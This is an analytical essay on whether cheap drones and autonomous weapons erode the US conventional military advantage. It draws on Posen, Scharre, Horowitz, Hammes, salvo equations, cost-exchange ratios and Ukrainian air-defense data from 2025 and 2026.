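# Will autonomous and semi-autonomous machines erode the conventional military advantage of the United States?

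## What is the American conventional advantage, and which machines are said to threaten it?

The conventional military advantage of the United States is its ability to defeat the non-nuclear forces of other states, far from its own territory and with losses it will accept. Since the end of the Cold War, it has depended on equipment that few other countries can afford to build, such as stealth aircraft, aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines, and on the people and bases that keep this equipment working. In Ukraine and on the Black Sea, cheap uncrewed machines have destroyed equipment worth many times their price. In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, Iran sent thousands of them against countries in its region, several of which host American bases. Paul Scharre (2026), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, argued in *Losing the War of the Future*, published in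 Foreign Affairs, that such machines, together with artificial intelligence, are ending American technological dominance. Other scholars think the machines change much less. The two sides disagree partly over facts and partly because the words "advantage," "autonomous" and "erode" are used loosely.

### What the advantage consists of

The political scientist Barry Posen (2003), in *Command of the Commons*, traced American power to control of three spaces that give access to most of the globe: the sea, outer space, and the air above about 15,000 feet. He defined command as getting far more military use out of these spaces than anyone else and being able to threaten to shut others out. It also means that a challenger would lose a fight over them and need a very long time before it could try again. Other countries can still sail and fly there in peacetime.

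Posen's categories still apply, though his numbers date from 2003. The US Navy then had 54 nuclear attack submarines and 12 aircraft carriers, and the larger, nuclear-powered carriers cost about $5 billion each. Satellites found targets and guided weapons to them. Specialized aircraft jammed enemy radars and fired missiles that home in on radar signals. Once they had suppressed the defenses, American bombers could fly above the reach of guns and shoulder-fired missiles and hit their targets. Other aircraft carried radars that could track ground vehicles from hundreds of kilometers away.

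Much of the rest of the advantage is logistics. The United States had military installations in about three dozen foreign countries and territories, tankers to refuel aircraft in flight, and stocks of tanks and trucks stored abroad so that troops could fly in and collect them. Allies hosted much of this, and there were enough of them that one refusal did not matter greatly. When Turkey would not let American troops attack Iraq from its territory in 2003, they attacked from the Persian Gulf instead. The United States also had highly trained crews and a research budget that, in 2001, nearly equaled the military spending of Germany and France combined. A rival that bought a few excellent aircraft would still lack almost everything else it needed to use them thousands of miles from home.

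The advantage was never complete. According to Posen, a much poorer adversary could rival American forces in areas including street and mountain fighting, terrorism, and air defense below 15,000 feet. Small drones fly below that height, where American command of the air was already weakest.

### How the United States built it

Pentagon officials often describe this history as a series of "offset strategies," in which better technology makes up for an enemy's larger numbers, though labels such as "first offset" came later. In the 1950s the Soviet Union had nearly three times as many conventional ground troops as the United States and its main allies in Europe. President Eisenhower thought that matching them would cripple the American economy, so he relied on nuclear weapons instead. By the 1970s the Soviet Union had a comparable nuclear arsenal and the threat to use such weapons had lost much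 of its credibility, so American planners turned to more accurate weapons.

Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, described the problem that guided weapons were meant to solve in a speech for the 25th anniversary of the 1991 Gulf War, the Department of War's *Mitchell Institute 25 Year Desert Storm Anniversary*. In 1944, about half the bombs dropped by the US Eighth Air Force landed more than 3,500 feet from the aim point, so commanders had to send many aircraft to hit a target. A guided weapon corrects its course in flight, so distance no longer reduces its accuracy, and a small force can do the work of a large one.

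The weapon still needs something to find the target and pass on its position. Work calls the connected sensors, command center and weapons a battle network. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, built an early version called Assault Breaker. A radar located enemy armor, a ground station processed the data, and missiles released smaller munitions over the tanks. In the last test, the munitions scored five direct hits on five stationary tanks. The program cost a little more than $200 million, and Work says Soviet planners grasped its implications faster than many American officers did.

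The Gulf War publicly demonstrated the American conventional advantage. An American-led coalition used stealth aircraft, satellites and guided bombs to defeat Iraq's large army in about six weeks, and lost few of its own people. Robert Work and Shawn Brimley (2014) point out in *20YY* that guided weapons made up less than 10 percent of the munitions American forces used in that war. By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the share was nearly 65 percent. The technology may explain only part of the victory. Posen cites research by Daryl Press, who found that Iraq's armored forces in and around Kuwait were still largely intact after weeks of bombing. Ground troops and attack helicopters had to finish them. Work was sure that the United States would have won whatever weapons it used. He gave a good deal of credit to realistic training in the 1970s and 1980s, which is harder for a rival to copy than a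 guided bomb.

In January 2014 Work and Brimley wrote that American preeminence in guided weapons was starting to erode as China, Russia and Iran acquired their own. Later that year Work joined the Pentagon and led a "third offset" to restore the lead over China and Russia with artificial intelligence and autonomous machines. So autonomy first entered this debate as a proposed American solution. Scharre, who helped with Work and Brimley's paper, now counts autonomy among the technologies in which the United States will have no lasting lead.

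### The machines

The word "drone" covers very different machines. The FPV drone, named for the "first-person view" its pilot gets through video goggles, is among the smaller ones. It is usually a small quadcopter carrying an explosive charge. It costs hundreds of dollars or a few thousand, and its range is from a few miles to perhaps a couple of dozen. It matters a great deal to soldiers in a trench, but it cannot cross a sea unless something carries it.

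A one-way attack drone resembles a slow, cheap cruise missile. The best known, the Iranian Shahed-136, is a small propeller aircraft that flies a preset route of hundreds of miles or more and explodes when it hits its target. Scharre puts its price at $35,000, though he notes recent estimates as low as $7,000. At sea, operators steer drone boats by remote link, sometimes for hundreds of miles, and run them into ships. A $300,000 boat can cripple a warship that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

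Defenders use interceptor drones, which fly out a short distance to destroy incoming drones by collision or with a small warhead. Scharre gives prices of about $15,000 for an American model called Merops and $125,000 for the larger Coyote, compared with $4 million for a Patriot interceptor missile. Low prices can therefore help the defender too, if it has bought enough interceptors in time.

The most expensive of these machines are uncrewed jets that accompany crewed fighters. The US Air Force calls them collaborative combat aircraft. A pilot in a nearby fighter assigns them tasks, such as carrying extra missiles or flying ahead into danger, and their software flies them. They can operate well beyond a front line, and they cost millions or tens of millions of dollars each, a fraction of the price of a modern fighter but thousands of times the price of an FPV drone. The Pentagon calls a machine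 "attritable" if its owner can afford to lose it in combat, so for a rich air force the term can cover expensive aircraft.

Most of the drones that armies have used so far are not autonomous in any strong sense. Human pilots fly them by remote control, or they follow preset routes. The Pentagon sorts weapons by what the human operator does, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out its categories:

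- A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected.
- A human-supervised weapon can choose targets itself, while a person watches and can stop it.
- An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets, once someone has activated it, with no further human intervention.

An FPV drone that its pilot steers all the way to impact would fall outside this scheme, because the Pentagon's directive exempts munitions that an operator guides by hand. If jamming cuts the radio link, many Ukrainian drones fly the last several hundred meters alone toward a target the pilot has already picked, which makes them semi-autonomous. A Shahed flying to fixed coordinates also attacks a place that a person chose, as do the Ukrainian long-range drones that navigate without GPS by comparing camera images with stored satellite pictures.

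Autonomous weapons have existed for decades. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an analysis in Just Security, cites the Israeli Harpy, which from the early 1990s could detect and attack enemy radars on its own. A more recent example is Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence describes as autonomous and which can reportedly use AI to choose its targets. Whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous often depends on the rules for using it, so the same machine can change category when the rules change. The American company Anduril sells a drone, the Altius, that can recognize and track targets by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each attack.

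Even a clear rule leaves hard cases. Just Security gives a hypothetical case in which a commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for them one by one, it is doubtful that they are still attacking a group that a person selected. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days and review it every year. These fine distinctions have mattered less in the wars fought so far than they may later, since low price and large numbers account for most of what these machines have done.

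### What it would mean to erode the advantage

Someone who says that drones erode the American advantage may be making any of three claims:

- Weaker states and armed groups can impose higher costs on American forces, in money, equipment or lives, even when those forces win.
- China can deny the United States victory in a war in China's own region, whatever the balance elsewhere.
- The United States loses its lead outright, because another country's conventional forces can match or beat its own.

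The war with Iran is mainly evidence about American losses. According to Foreign Affairs, Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones over 39 days. Iranian attacks destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, and seven American service members died. Such losses count as erosion because the American advantage is worth less if using it does too much harm to American forces. A president who expects that harm may decide against a war that an earlier president would have fought. But these losses did not give Iran the means to fight the United States far from Iranian territory.

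The worry that China could deny American forces access to the western Pacific predates the worry about drones and began with missiles. Work and Brimley observed in 2014 that Chinese ballistic missiles could already reach American bases throughout East Asia and carriers operating inside the "second island chain," the line of islands that runs south from Japan through Guam. Drones play little part in that argument. Anyone who blames drones for the American position near Taiwan has to show what they add to the existing missile threat.

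By Posen's definition, the United States would lose its lead outright only if another country could win a contest for the sea, the air and space. Cheap machines alone would not give a country that ability. It could build millions of FPV drones and still have no tankers, few foreign bases and no way to keep a fleet supplied across an ocean.

Scharre calls the American military the most powerful in the world, but he thinks it can no longer count on having better technology than its opponents. Stealth and precision weapons came out of government programs, and other countries took decades to copy them. Small drones come from the hobby market, and commercial AI spreads within months, so he expects no lasting American edge in either. He thinks success will depend on who learns to use the new tools first. Britain, for example, pioneered the aircraft carrier but gave control of naval aviation to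 its air force, and by the Second World War it had fallen behind Japan and the United States. Scharre believes the United States can remain the leading military power if it changes how it buys weapons and organizes its forces. Otherwise, he expects more determined competitors to overtake it. He also cites the scholar Stephen Biddle, who found that in land wars between 1956 and 1992 the two sides' technology was on average less than three years apart. This finding makes the warning less alarming, because if near-equality in equipment is normal in war, an army can lose its technological lead and keep winning.

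Skeptics start from roughly that point. They accept that drones are cheap and deadly, but expect armies to add them to their existing artillery, aircraft and infantry, much as they added earlier weapons. The stronger side can buy drones too. It can also learn to hide, disperse and coordinate its forces, which makes most new weapons less effective, and it keeps the satellites, submarines and trained crews that took decades to assemble. Skeptics can point to the same war with Iran, in which American aircraft carried out more than 13,000 strikes and dominated the sky using fairly traditional airpower. The Black Sea fits their view less well, because Ukraine used drone boats and antiship missiles to sink 13 ships of a far stronger Russian fleet in two years.

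## Why might large numbers of cheap machines favor the weaker side?

Ukraine could do this to a stronger fleet partly because accurate weapons no longer require a superpower's budget. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official from 2022 to 2024, calls this change "precise mass." *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, which he wrote with Kahn in March 2026, defines it as the use of cheap, increasingly autonomous and highly accurate systems in large numbers. Armies long had to choose between firing thousands of shells, most of which they expected to miss, and buying far fewer guided weapons. If a weak state can now have both accuracy and numbers, it can threaten American ships, aircraft and bases without building anything like the American military.

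### How accuracy became cheap

For about two decades after the Gulf War, the United States had a near-monopoly on long-range precision strike. Horowitz and Schwartz (2024), in *Stealth and Scale*, give three reasons. A country needed a complete battle network, because sensors, bombers and guided munitions were of little use without one another. Most of the equipment was very expensive. Its operators also needed long training and a doctrine for using the equipment together. They scored countries on eight technologies, including satellites, submarines and cruise missiles, and found that the United States had kept a large lead since at least the late 1980s. Their statistical analysis suggests that this lead discouraged some rivals from competing on the same terms. For example, a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that Iran had chosen asymmetric warfare because its enemy had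 better technology.

The scores reflect qualities such as range, payload and speed, but not how many weapons a country has. They would therefore not show the change Horowitz describes, in which a country acquires large amounts of mediocre equipment.

Smartphones and other consumer electronics have made drone components much cheaper. According to Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, a GPS receiver now costs 0.13 percent of what the US Army's portable set cost in 1980, and weighs 0.029 percent as much. Cameras, data storage and computer chips have also become much cheaper and lighter. Davis expects demand to keep growing, for a reason the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in nineteenth-century Britain. More efficient engines made coal cheaper to use, so people found new uses for it and burned more. Davis calculates that an army can buy more than 130 FPV drones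 for the price of one Javelin, an antitank missile that a soldier can carry. If only one drone in ten hits, the army still gets 13 hits, although this comparison overstates the drones' advantage because it treats each hit as equal to a Javelin's.

T. X. Hammes, a retired US Marine colonel, made a similar argument before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. His *Key Technologies and the Revolution of Small, Smart, and Cheap* (2020) describes a drone that a University of Virginia team built in 2014. The team printed the body in a day, added a small motor and two batteries, and used an Android phone to guide it. The drone cost $800 and had a range of about 30 miles. Hammes estimated that a factory with 1,000 fast 3D printers could make 100,000 such bodies a day, and that assembly and shipping would then limit production.

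A drone that small cannot carry much explosive, but Hammes argued that it often needs only to "bring the detonator," because parked aircraft, fuel trucks and ammunition dumps supply the rest of the explosion. Russian-backed separatists had already used small drones to drop thermite grenades on Ukrainian ammunition dumps, causing enormous losses. Against armored vehicles, a drone could carry a charge of a few pounds that fires a slug of metal. A small drone could also put a warship out of action without sinking it by hitting its radar, or an armed and fueled aircraft on a carrier's deck. Hammes cited accidental fires on three American carriers as evidence that a small explosion in such a place can disable a ship for weeks or months.

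In an earlier essay for the Cato Institute, Hammes explained why this would hurt the United States in particular. Small states and armed groups could strike the ports and airfields that American forces use to enter a war, and threaten the countries that host those forces. He imagined the Islamic State showing Kuwait that it could hit an airliner at the country's airport, then offering not to do so if Kuwait withdrew landing rights from its enemies. He also thought drones might make defense stronger than attack, as machine guns and artillery did in the First World War. That would hurt a country that has to cross an ocean and move into range more than an opponent that can stay where it is. Troops on land can also hide until they fire, while ships and aircraft reveal their position by moving.

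On this reasoning, drones help whoever is defending nearby territory, as weak states usually are when they fight the United States. A weak state that tried to conquer a neighbor would face the same kind of drones. Hammes also expected thousands of drones to hunt for targets on their own, which most drones used so far cannot do.

Neither Hammes nor Horowitz bases the case on cheap weapons being better than expensive ones. Horowitz and Schwartz think submarines and stealth aircraft will survive because an enemy cannot find them to attack them, and they want the United States to buy both cheap and expensive weapons. According to a Hoover Institution essay, swarms of drones cannot destroy hardened or deeply buried targets.

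### What the mathematics of numbers implies

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote equations that show why numbers can outweigh quality. Suppose one side has A machines and the other has B, and all of them fire continuously at the enemy. Each machine on the first side destroys enemy machines at a rate a, and each machine on the second side does so at a rate b. The losses are then:

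- The first side loses machines at the rate b × B.
- The second side loses machines at the rate a × A.

Together these rules imply that a × A² − b × B² stays constant throughout the fight. If it is positive, the first side wins. Fighting strength is therefore quality multiplied by the square of the number, which is why the result is known as the square law. The number is squared because a larger side does more damage per minute and also spreads the enemy's fire over more machines.

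Under Lanchester's square law, if 300 machines fight 100 of equal quality, the larger side destroys all 100 and still has about 283, the square root of 300² − 100². The smaller side would need machines nine times as good to fight to a draw. If two countries spend the same amount and one buys machines at a third of the price, it gets three times as many and wins as long as each is more than a ninth as good as the other country's.

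The square law holds only if every machine can reach the enemy, aim at a surviving target and switch to another as soon as that one is destroyed. Both sides must also fight on without retreat or reinforcement. If they fire blindly into an area instead, the larger force presents more targets, and strength becomes quality times number. A threefold edge in quality is then enough to offset a threefold edge in numbers. American forces have tried to avoid the conditions of the square law, as in 1991, when they hit Iraqi units that could not shoot back.

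The law also fits one-way attack drones badly. A tank can fire again after it destroys a target, but a Shahed destroys itself in the attack, so it is closer to ammunition than to a soldier. Davis points out that drones and missiles arrive in salvos and that defenders can intercept them, which they generally cannot do with tank or artillery shells.

Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain and researcher, devised a different equation for this kind of fighting:

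ships lost = (incoming shots − shots stopped) ÷ hits needed to disable one ship

Four ships that can each stop 12 shots can together stop 48. If the enemy fires 48, the fleet loses nothing. If the enemy fires 56, or one-sixth more, eight get through, which is enough to disable all four ships if each fails after two hits. At $35,000 each, the extra eight weapons would cost $280,000. A basic Shahed could not hit a moving ship, so an attacker would need a version with a sensor or a live link to an operator. According to Davis, Hughes set out to show that a navy should concentrate its strength in fewer, more capable ships, but his own equations led him to the opposite conclusion. A weaker fleet that spreads out and fires first can destroy a stronger one.

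The sudden collapse in this example depends on a simplification. Hughes's basic equation treats the salvo as a single wave of accurate shots, spread evenly over the ships, and assumes that each ship will certainly stop a fixed number of them. Real interceptors sometimes miss. If the four ships still engage 48 shots but stop only 90 percent of them, nearly five get through, enough to disable two ships. Losses therefore begin before the salvo exceeds the number of shots the ships can engage, and they climb more gradually than the basic equation implies.

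The equation also leaves out what happens before and after a salvo. The attacker has to find the fleet, and the fleet may destroy the launchers before they fire or lure the weapons toward decoys. After one salvo, the ships may not have enough missiles left to stop another.

Russia's raids on Ukraine are a rough test of whether large salvos overwhelm a defense. In the spring of 2026, Russia launched raids of more than 500 drones about four times a month. Welsch, in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVII*, a monthly analysis built on a database of more than 100,000 air attacks, found that these raids were no more successful than smaller ones. On June 2, Ukraine stopped 92 percent of the drones while also facing 73 missiles. But the big raids were spread across a large country, often over many hours, so most places never faced the whole salvo. The danger Hughes described is greatest for a single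 ship or airfield that many weapons reach within a minute or two. Welsch reports that over the Black Sea, as many as 50 drones sometimes arrive within 30 seconds.

### The cost of stopping a drone

Even a defense that stops every shot may be too expensive to sustain. Analysts measure this with the cost-exchange ratio, which is what the defender spends to stop an attack divided by what the attacker spends to launch it. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million and a Shahed drone about $35,000, so the ratio is about 114 to 1. Air Force Times (2026) gives 85 to 1 because it prices the Patriot at $3 million.

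A cheap interceptor can reverse the ratio, even if it often misses. The average cost of a kill is the price of one shot divided by the share of shots that succeed. A $3,000 interceptor drone that succeeds 60 percent of the time costs $5,000 per kill, so the defender spends one dollar for every seven that the attacker spends. The table below repeats this calculation for other weapons. It uses the 60 percent rate for all of them only to show how misses raise the cost, and their real success rates will differ. A ratio below 1 favors the defender.

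| Weapon | Price per shot | Ratio if every shot hits | Ratio if 60% hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $4 million | 114 | 190 |
| NASAMS missile | About $1 million | 29 | 48 |
| Coyote interceptor drone | $125,000 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Merops interceptor drone | $15,000 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $3,000 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

These ratios all depend on the price of a Shahed, which nobody outside the factories knows exactly. If it costs $7,000, the lowest estimate Scharre mentions, a defender who shoots one down for $5,000 spends only $2,000 less than the attacker. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, says a Shahed can cost $100,000 or more, and at $100,000 the Patriot's ratio would fall to 40 to 1. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defense minister, said in April 2026 that interceptors cost "dozens of times less" than Shaheds, which is true only near the top of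 that price range. None of these figures includes the radars, vehicles and crews that the defender must also pay for.

The ratio of the missile's cost to the drone's is a poor guide to whether a defender should fire, because it ignores the value of what the drone is about to hit. Welsch estimates that a quarter of the Russian drones that got past Ukrainian defenses in May 2026 missed their targets anyway. If a drone has a 75 percent chance of hitting, a $4 million Patriot missile that is sure to stop it is worth firing when the target is worth more than about $5.3 million. Radars and aircraft are worth far more than that, and most commanders would not apply this test to a barracks full of people. But if a cheaper weapon could stop the drone in time, firing a Patriot wastes money whatever the ratio.

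The two sides' budgets also matter. A thousand Shahed drones cost about $35 million, and a thousand Patriot interceptors cost $4 billion. Spending $4 billion this way would be ruinous for Iran or Ukraine. The United States spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on defense and could pay it, at least for a while.

The United States could not buy the missiles quickly. Horowitz and Kahn report that Lockheed Martin made only about 600 Patriot interceptors in 2025 and hopes to make 2,000 a year by 2027. At the 2025 rate, replacing a thousand would take 20 months. Ukraine alone used about 700 in four winter months, according to Just Security, and the war with Iran then used up a large share of the world's remaining stock. An attacker can therefore gain even from a drone that is shot down, because the missile fired at it is no longer available to stop a ballistic missile, which cheap interceptors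 cannot do.

Cheap defenses also have to be in the right place. Suppose one interceptor crew can protect everything within 20 kilometers, an area of about 1,250 square kilometers. Ukraine would need roughly 480 crews to cover its territory, even with no overlap. The attacker can concentrate its whole raid on one crew's area, so each crew may need far more interceptors than it will use on an average night. A country that defends only a few bases has less ground to cover, but each base still has to be ready for the largest raid.

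### Ukraine's interceptor drones

In 2020 Hammes doubted that any existing system could defeat swarms of autonomous drones, but he mentioned a competition in which American military academies flew mixed swarms of 25 drones against each other. Ukraine has since made drones the main weapon against other drones, though it mostly uses them one at a time and with human operators.

Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026) explains how Ukraine intercepts Shahed drones. Radars, cameras and microphones track an incoming Shahed, whose piston engine makes a distinctive sound. An operator then launches toward it a small electric quadcopter with a camera and a computer that can recognize the target. Automated guidance steers the quadcopter over the last stretch, so the operator needs less skill. Software has to combine the sensor readings and assign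 each target to a crew. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* therefore warns that the United States cannot copy the Ukrainian defense just by buying the interceptors. It would also need trained units, reliable communications and frequent software updates.

Ukraine makes these interceptors in far larger numbers than any factory makes missiles. CSIS cites Ukrainian figures of more than 100,000 produced in 2025 and nearly 950 delivered a day that December. Lockheed was making fewer than two Patriot interceptors a day. In the first four months of 2026, Ukrainian forces received twice as many interceptor drones as in all of 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine doubled all of 2025's interceptor drones in just four months* (2026). The Sting, a common model, costs about $2,300. Another, the P1-Sun, costs about $3,000 and brought down more than 3,000 Shaheds between January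 and late April 2026.

Ukrainian officials say that more than 60 percent of interceptor missions succeed, and President Zelensky has put the average at 68 percent. They also say that Ukraine stops about 90 percent of incoming drones. The overall rate can be higher because a crew that misses can try again, and other weapons can also engage the drone. With a 60 percent chance each time, two attempts would stop 84 percent of drones and three would stop about 94 percent, if one miss does not make another more likely. The defense therefore depends heavily on having time for a second and third shot.

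The interceptors arrived in large numbers just as Ukraine's results were getting worse. The share of long-range drones stopped had fallen from 98 percent in February 2025 to as low as 80 percent in October 2025, according to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation that supports Welsch's work. It recovered to 91.5 percent in May 2026, even though Russia launched 7,503 drones that month, a record at the time. Welsch counts 634 that got through, down from 1,077 in October 2025. He credits both the interceptors and better coordination, and the interceptors cannot have done it alone. The Ukrainian Air Force said in February 2026 that they accounted for about 30 percent of the drones it destroyed (Romanenko, 2026, *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*). Around Kyiv, they accounted for more than 70 percent of the Shaheds shot down that month.

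Russian drones remained economical even when this defense was most effective. Welsch found that they struck 458 locations in May. If each drone cost $35,000, Russia spent about $570,000 per location struck, and probably less, since some drones were cheap decoys. This supports Horowitz and Schwartz's point that an attacker can afford to lose 80 or 90 percent of its drones.

Claims that Ukraine stops "more than 90 percent" of Shaheds usually cover every defensive weapon, including fighter aircraft and expensive missiles, and often count drones that jamming has thrown off course. They may also count machines that are not Shaheds. For October 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 4,455 propeller drones, including light Gerbera drones and Parodiya decoys. The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence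 neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* excludes those and reports that Ukraine destroyed 4,859 of 6,473 Shahed-type drones, or 75 percent. If the two counts agree on the jet-powered models, then about half of the 4,455 were Gerberas and decoys. A defender that cannot tell decoys from armed drones has to stop both, but Russia sends decoys so that Ukraine will waste effort on them.

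The records officials announce for interceptor drones have the same problem. Fedorov said interceptors downed more than 33,000 Russian drones in March. Russia launched fewer than a quarter as many long-range drones that month, so most of the drones downed must have been small reconnaissance and attack drones near the front.

### Guns, jammers and beams

Besides interceptor drones, cheap defenses include guns and guided rockets. A burst of gunfire costs much less than a missile, and Ukraine uses both crewed guns on trucks and automated turrets against Shaheds. Guns reach only a few kilometers, so they have to be almost under the drone's path. Guided rockets reach farther. The American APKWS, an old unguided rocket fitted with a laser-guidance kit, costs tens of thousands of dollars, close to the price of the drone it destroys. An aircraft can carry many of these rockets, but someone has to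 keep a laser on the target until the rocket hits.

Jamming uses no ammunition. Transmitters can drown out or fake the satellite signals that a drone uses to navigate, or cut its link to its pilot. Welsch reports that one Ukrainian system, Lima, has made even Russia's Kinzhal ballistic missiles miss by a wide margin. Russia has responded by fitting its drones with antennas that resist jamming, many of them from China. Greater autonomy is also already helping the attacker, since some newer models can keep following a target after they lose contact with their operator.

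Lasers and high-power microwaves could have the lowest cost per shot, because they need little more than electricity. A laser has to stay on one drone long enough to burn through it. A microwave weapon damages electronics and can affect several drones at once, but only at short range. Hammes noted in 2020 that dust, haze and moisture weaken lasers, that reflective paint can protect drones against them, and that manufacturers can shield a drone's electronics against microwaves. Shielding raises the drone's price, which helps the defender a little. Neither weapon has yet played a large part in Ukraine. The armed forces' October report credits aircraft, surface-to-air missiles, mobile gun crews, drone operators and electronic warfare.

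Bad weather limits interceptor drones too. Their operators have to see the target, at least through a camera. Welsch reports that fog makes this much harder, particularly over the sea, where there are no landmarks to navigate by.

### Faster drones

Ukraine defended well against propeller-driven Shaheds, but less well once Russia began using jet engines. Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026). *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* (Welsch) found that the share of all long-range drones that Ukraine stopped fell from 90.1 percent to 86.8 percent between those two months. By September, Russia was launching 2,730 jet-powered drones a month, and Ukraine stopped only about 55 percent of them.

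Faster drones leave the defender less time to try again after a miss. A propeller-driven Shahed flies at up to 185 kilometers per hour, so a crew whose radar detects it 50 kilometers away has about 16 minutes to respond. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026) puts the speed of jet-powered versions at around 400 kilometers per hour, which leaves the crew less than eight minutes. Newer models can reach 500 or 600 kilometers per hour, faster than most of the interceptors Ukraine had built. They can also fly higher, beyond the reach of many guns.

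Ukraine's results against the jets have improved quickly since September:

| Period in 2026 | Jet-powered drones stopped | Propeller-driven drones stopped |
|---|---|---|
| September | 55% | No comparable figure |
| October | 66% | 89% |
| November 22–28 | 77% | 91%, including decoys |
| Early December | At least 80% | 95–100%, depending on weather |

These figures all come from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in showing progress, and the December ones are a commander's estimates. But the trend is too steep for modest exaggeration to explain. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, reports that 255 jet-powered drones still got through in the last full week of November, compared with about 70 of all other types. Jets made up a little under 60 percent of the drones Russia launched that week but almost 80 percent of those Ukraine failed to stop.

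Meduza reports that Russia's faster, jet-powered drones cost several times as much as the older ones, and that the first model had a shorter range and a smaller warhead. Russia's total launches fell from about 7,500 in May to fewer than 5,000 in July as its factories switched to the jets, though they had risen again by October. Making a drone fast, high-flying and resistant to jamming makes it more like a cruise missile, and more expensive. Russia's Banderol, a small jet-powered cruise missile, costs about a tenth as much as a Patriot interceptor, which would put it at roughly $400,000. A poor country could not afford tens of thousands of them.

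Russia's jet-powered drones have also made defense more expensive. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said on December 6 that F-16 fighters bring down 40 percent of them and that the air force is short of the missiles those fighters use (Fenbert 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). Ukraine put its first jet-powered interceptor into service in August. An engineer on another program told The Kyiv Independent that his team's faster prototypes cost little more than its current models (*As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*). If the prototypes work in large numbers at that price, the cost-exchange ratio will favor the defender against jets as well.

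## Why do some scholars expect the stronger military to keep its lead?

Ukraine's recovery against jet-powered drones fits an older theory of air warfare. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, *International Security*, 2022) describes air warfare as a contest between attackers who try to avoid detection and defenders who try to find them. Winning takes expensive equipment and well-trained people, and strong states have more of both. Calcara and colleagues therefore expect drones to widen the gaps between strong and weak militaries. They wrote before armies used FPV drones or interceptor drones in large numbers, and they studied mainly large drones, so their findings may not hold for small, cheap ones.

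### The contest between hiding and finding

The theory starts with the 1960s, when better radars, electronics and missiles let defenders hit almost any aircraft they could detect. Israel lost 50 aircraft in the first three days of the 1973 war. Aircraft became similarly dangerous to anything they could detect on the ground. Since then, each side has had to find the enemy without giving away its own position.

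An aircraft has almost nothing to hide behind and stands out on radar against an empty sky. A missile battery can hide among trees or buildings, but its radar has to transmit to search, and the enemy can trace the signal. So the crew has to limit how long the radar transmits and move quickly once the enemy finds the battery.

An attack on a modern air defense is a sequence of tasks with little room for error. Reconnaissance aircraft locate the radars, and planners plot a route through the gaps between them. Decoys prompt hidden crews to switch on their radars so that missiles can home in on the signals. Jammers blind the radars that survive, and the strike aircraft then fly through. The defender links several kinds of radar, missile and gun to cover one another's weaknesses, and changes radar frequencies to escape the jamming. Each side has to keep improving to keep up with the other.

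Radar can detect drones too, so they are part of this contest. *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* (2022), by four of the five authors, found that small size protects a drone less than many people assume. A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so an aircraft must reflect one-sixteenth as much energy to halve the range at which a radar detects it. A Russian early-warning radar can detect a large armed drone up to 126 miles away, according to *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology* (2022), by the same four authors. If the drone reflected only a sixteenth as much energy, the radar would still detect it at 63 miles. A Turkish TB2, the drone that features most in their cases, needs about 45 minutes to fly that far.

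Flying slowly can help a drone because radars usually filter out slow objects, but operators can change that setting, and guns and fighters can hit a slow drone more easily. Flying low works better because the curve of the earth hides the drone. A radar ten meters above flat ground cannot detect a drone flying at 100 meters more than about 54 kilometers away. A radar on an aircraft at 9,000 meters has a line of sight to the same drone from about 430 kilometers, but few countries can afford to keep such aircraft in the air around the clock.

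### Three wars

The authors tested the theory on three wars that commentators had called proof of a drone revolution: western Libya in 2019 and 2020, the Syrian civil war, and the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh. If the evidence for a revolution was weak in these wars, it was unlikely to be stronger in wars with fewer drones. The quality of air defenses and crews also varied between and during the wars, so the authors could see whether drones did worse as the defense improved. They reasoned that a real revolution should let drones get past air defenses, help the weaker side and make close combat unnecessary.

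In Libya, the internationally recognized government in Tripoli fought the forces of General Khalifa Haftar, who at first had much more foreign support. Turkey gave the government 12 TB2 drones in mid-2019. Haftar's Russian-made air defenses, which the United Arab Emirates had supplied, destroyed nearly all of them within a few months. From November, Turkey sent surface-to-air missiles, jammers and skilled operators. The missiles shot down Haftar's drones and the jammers disrupted his radars, so the government could resume its drone strikes. In May 2020 Haftar's crews switched off their radars and aimed with cameras. They shot down several Turkish drones, but Haftar had already lost the campaign. Between early 2019 and mid-2020 the government lost 22 of its 24 drones.

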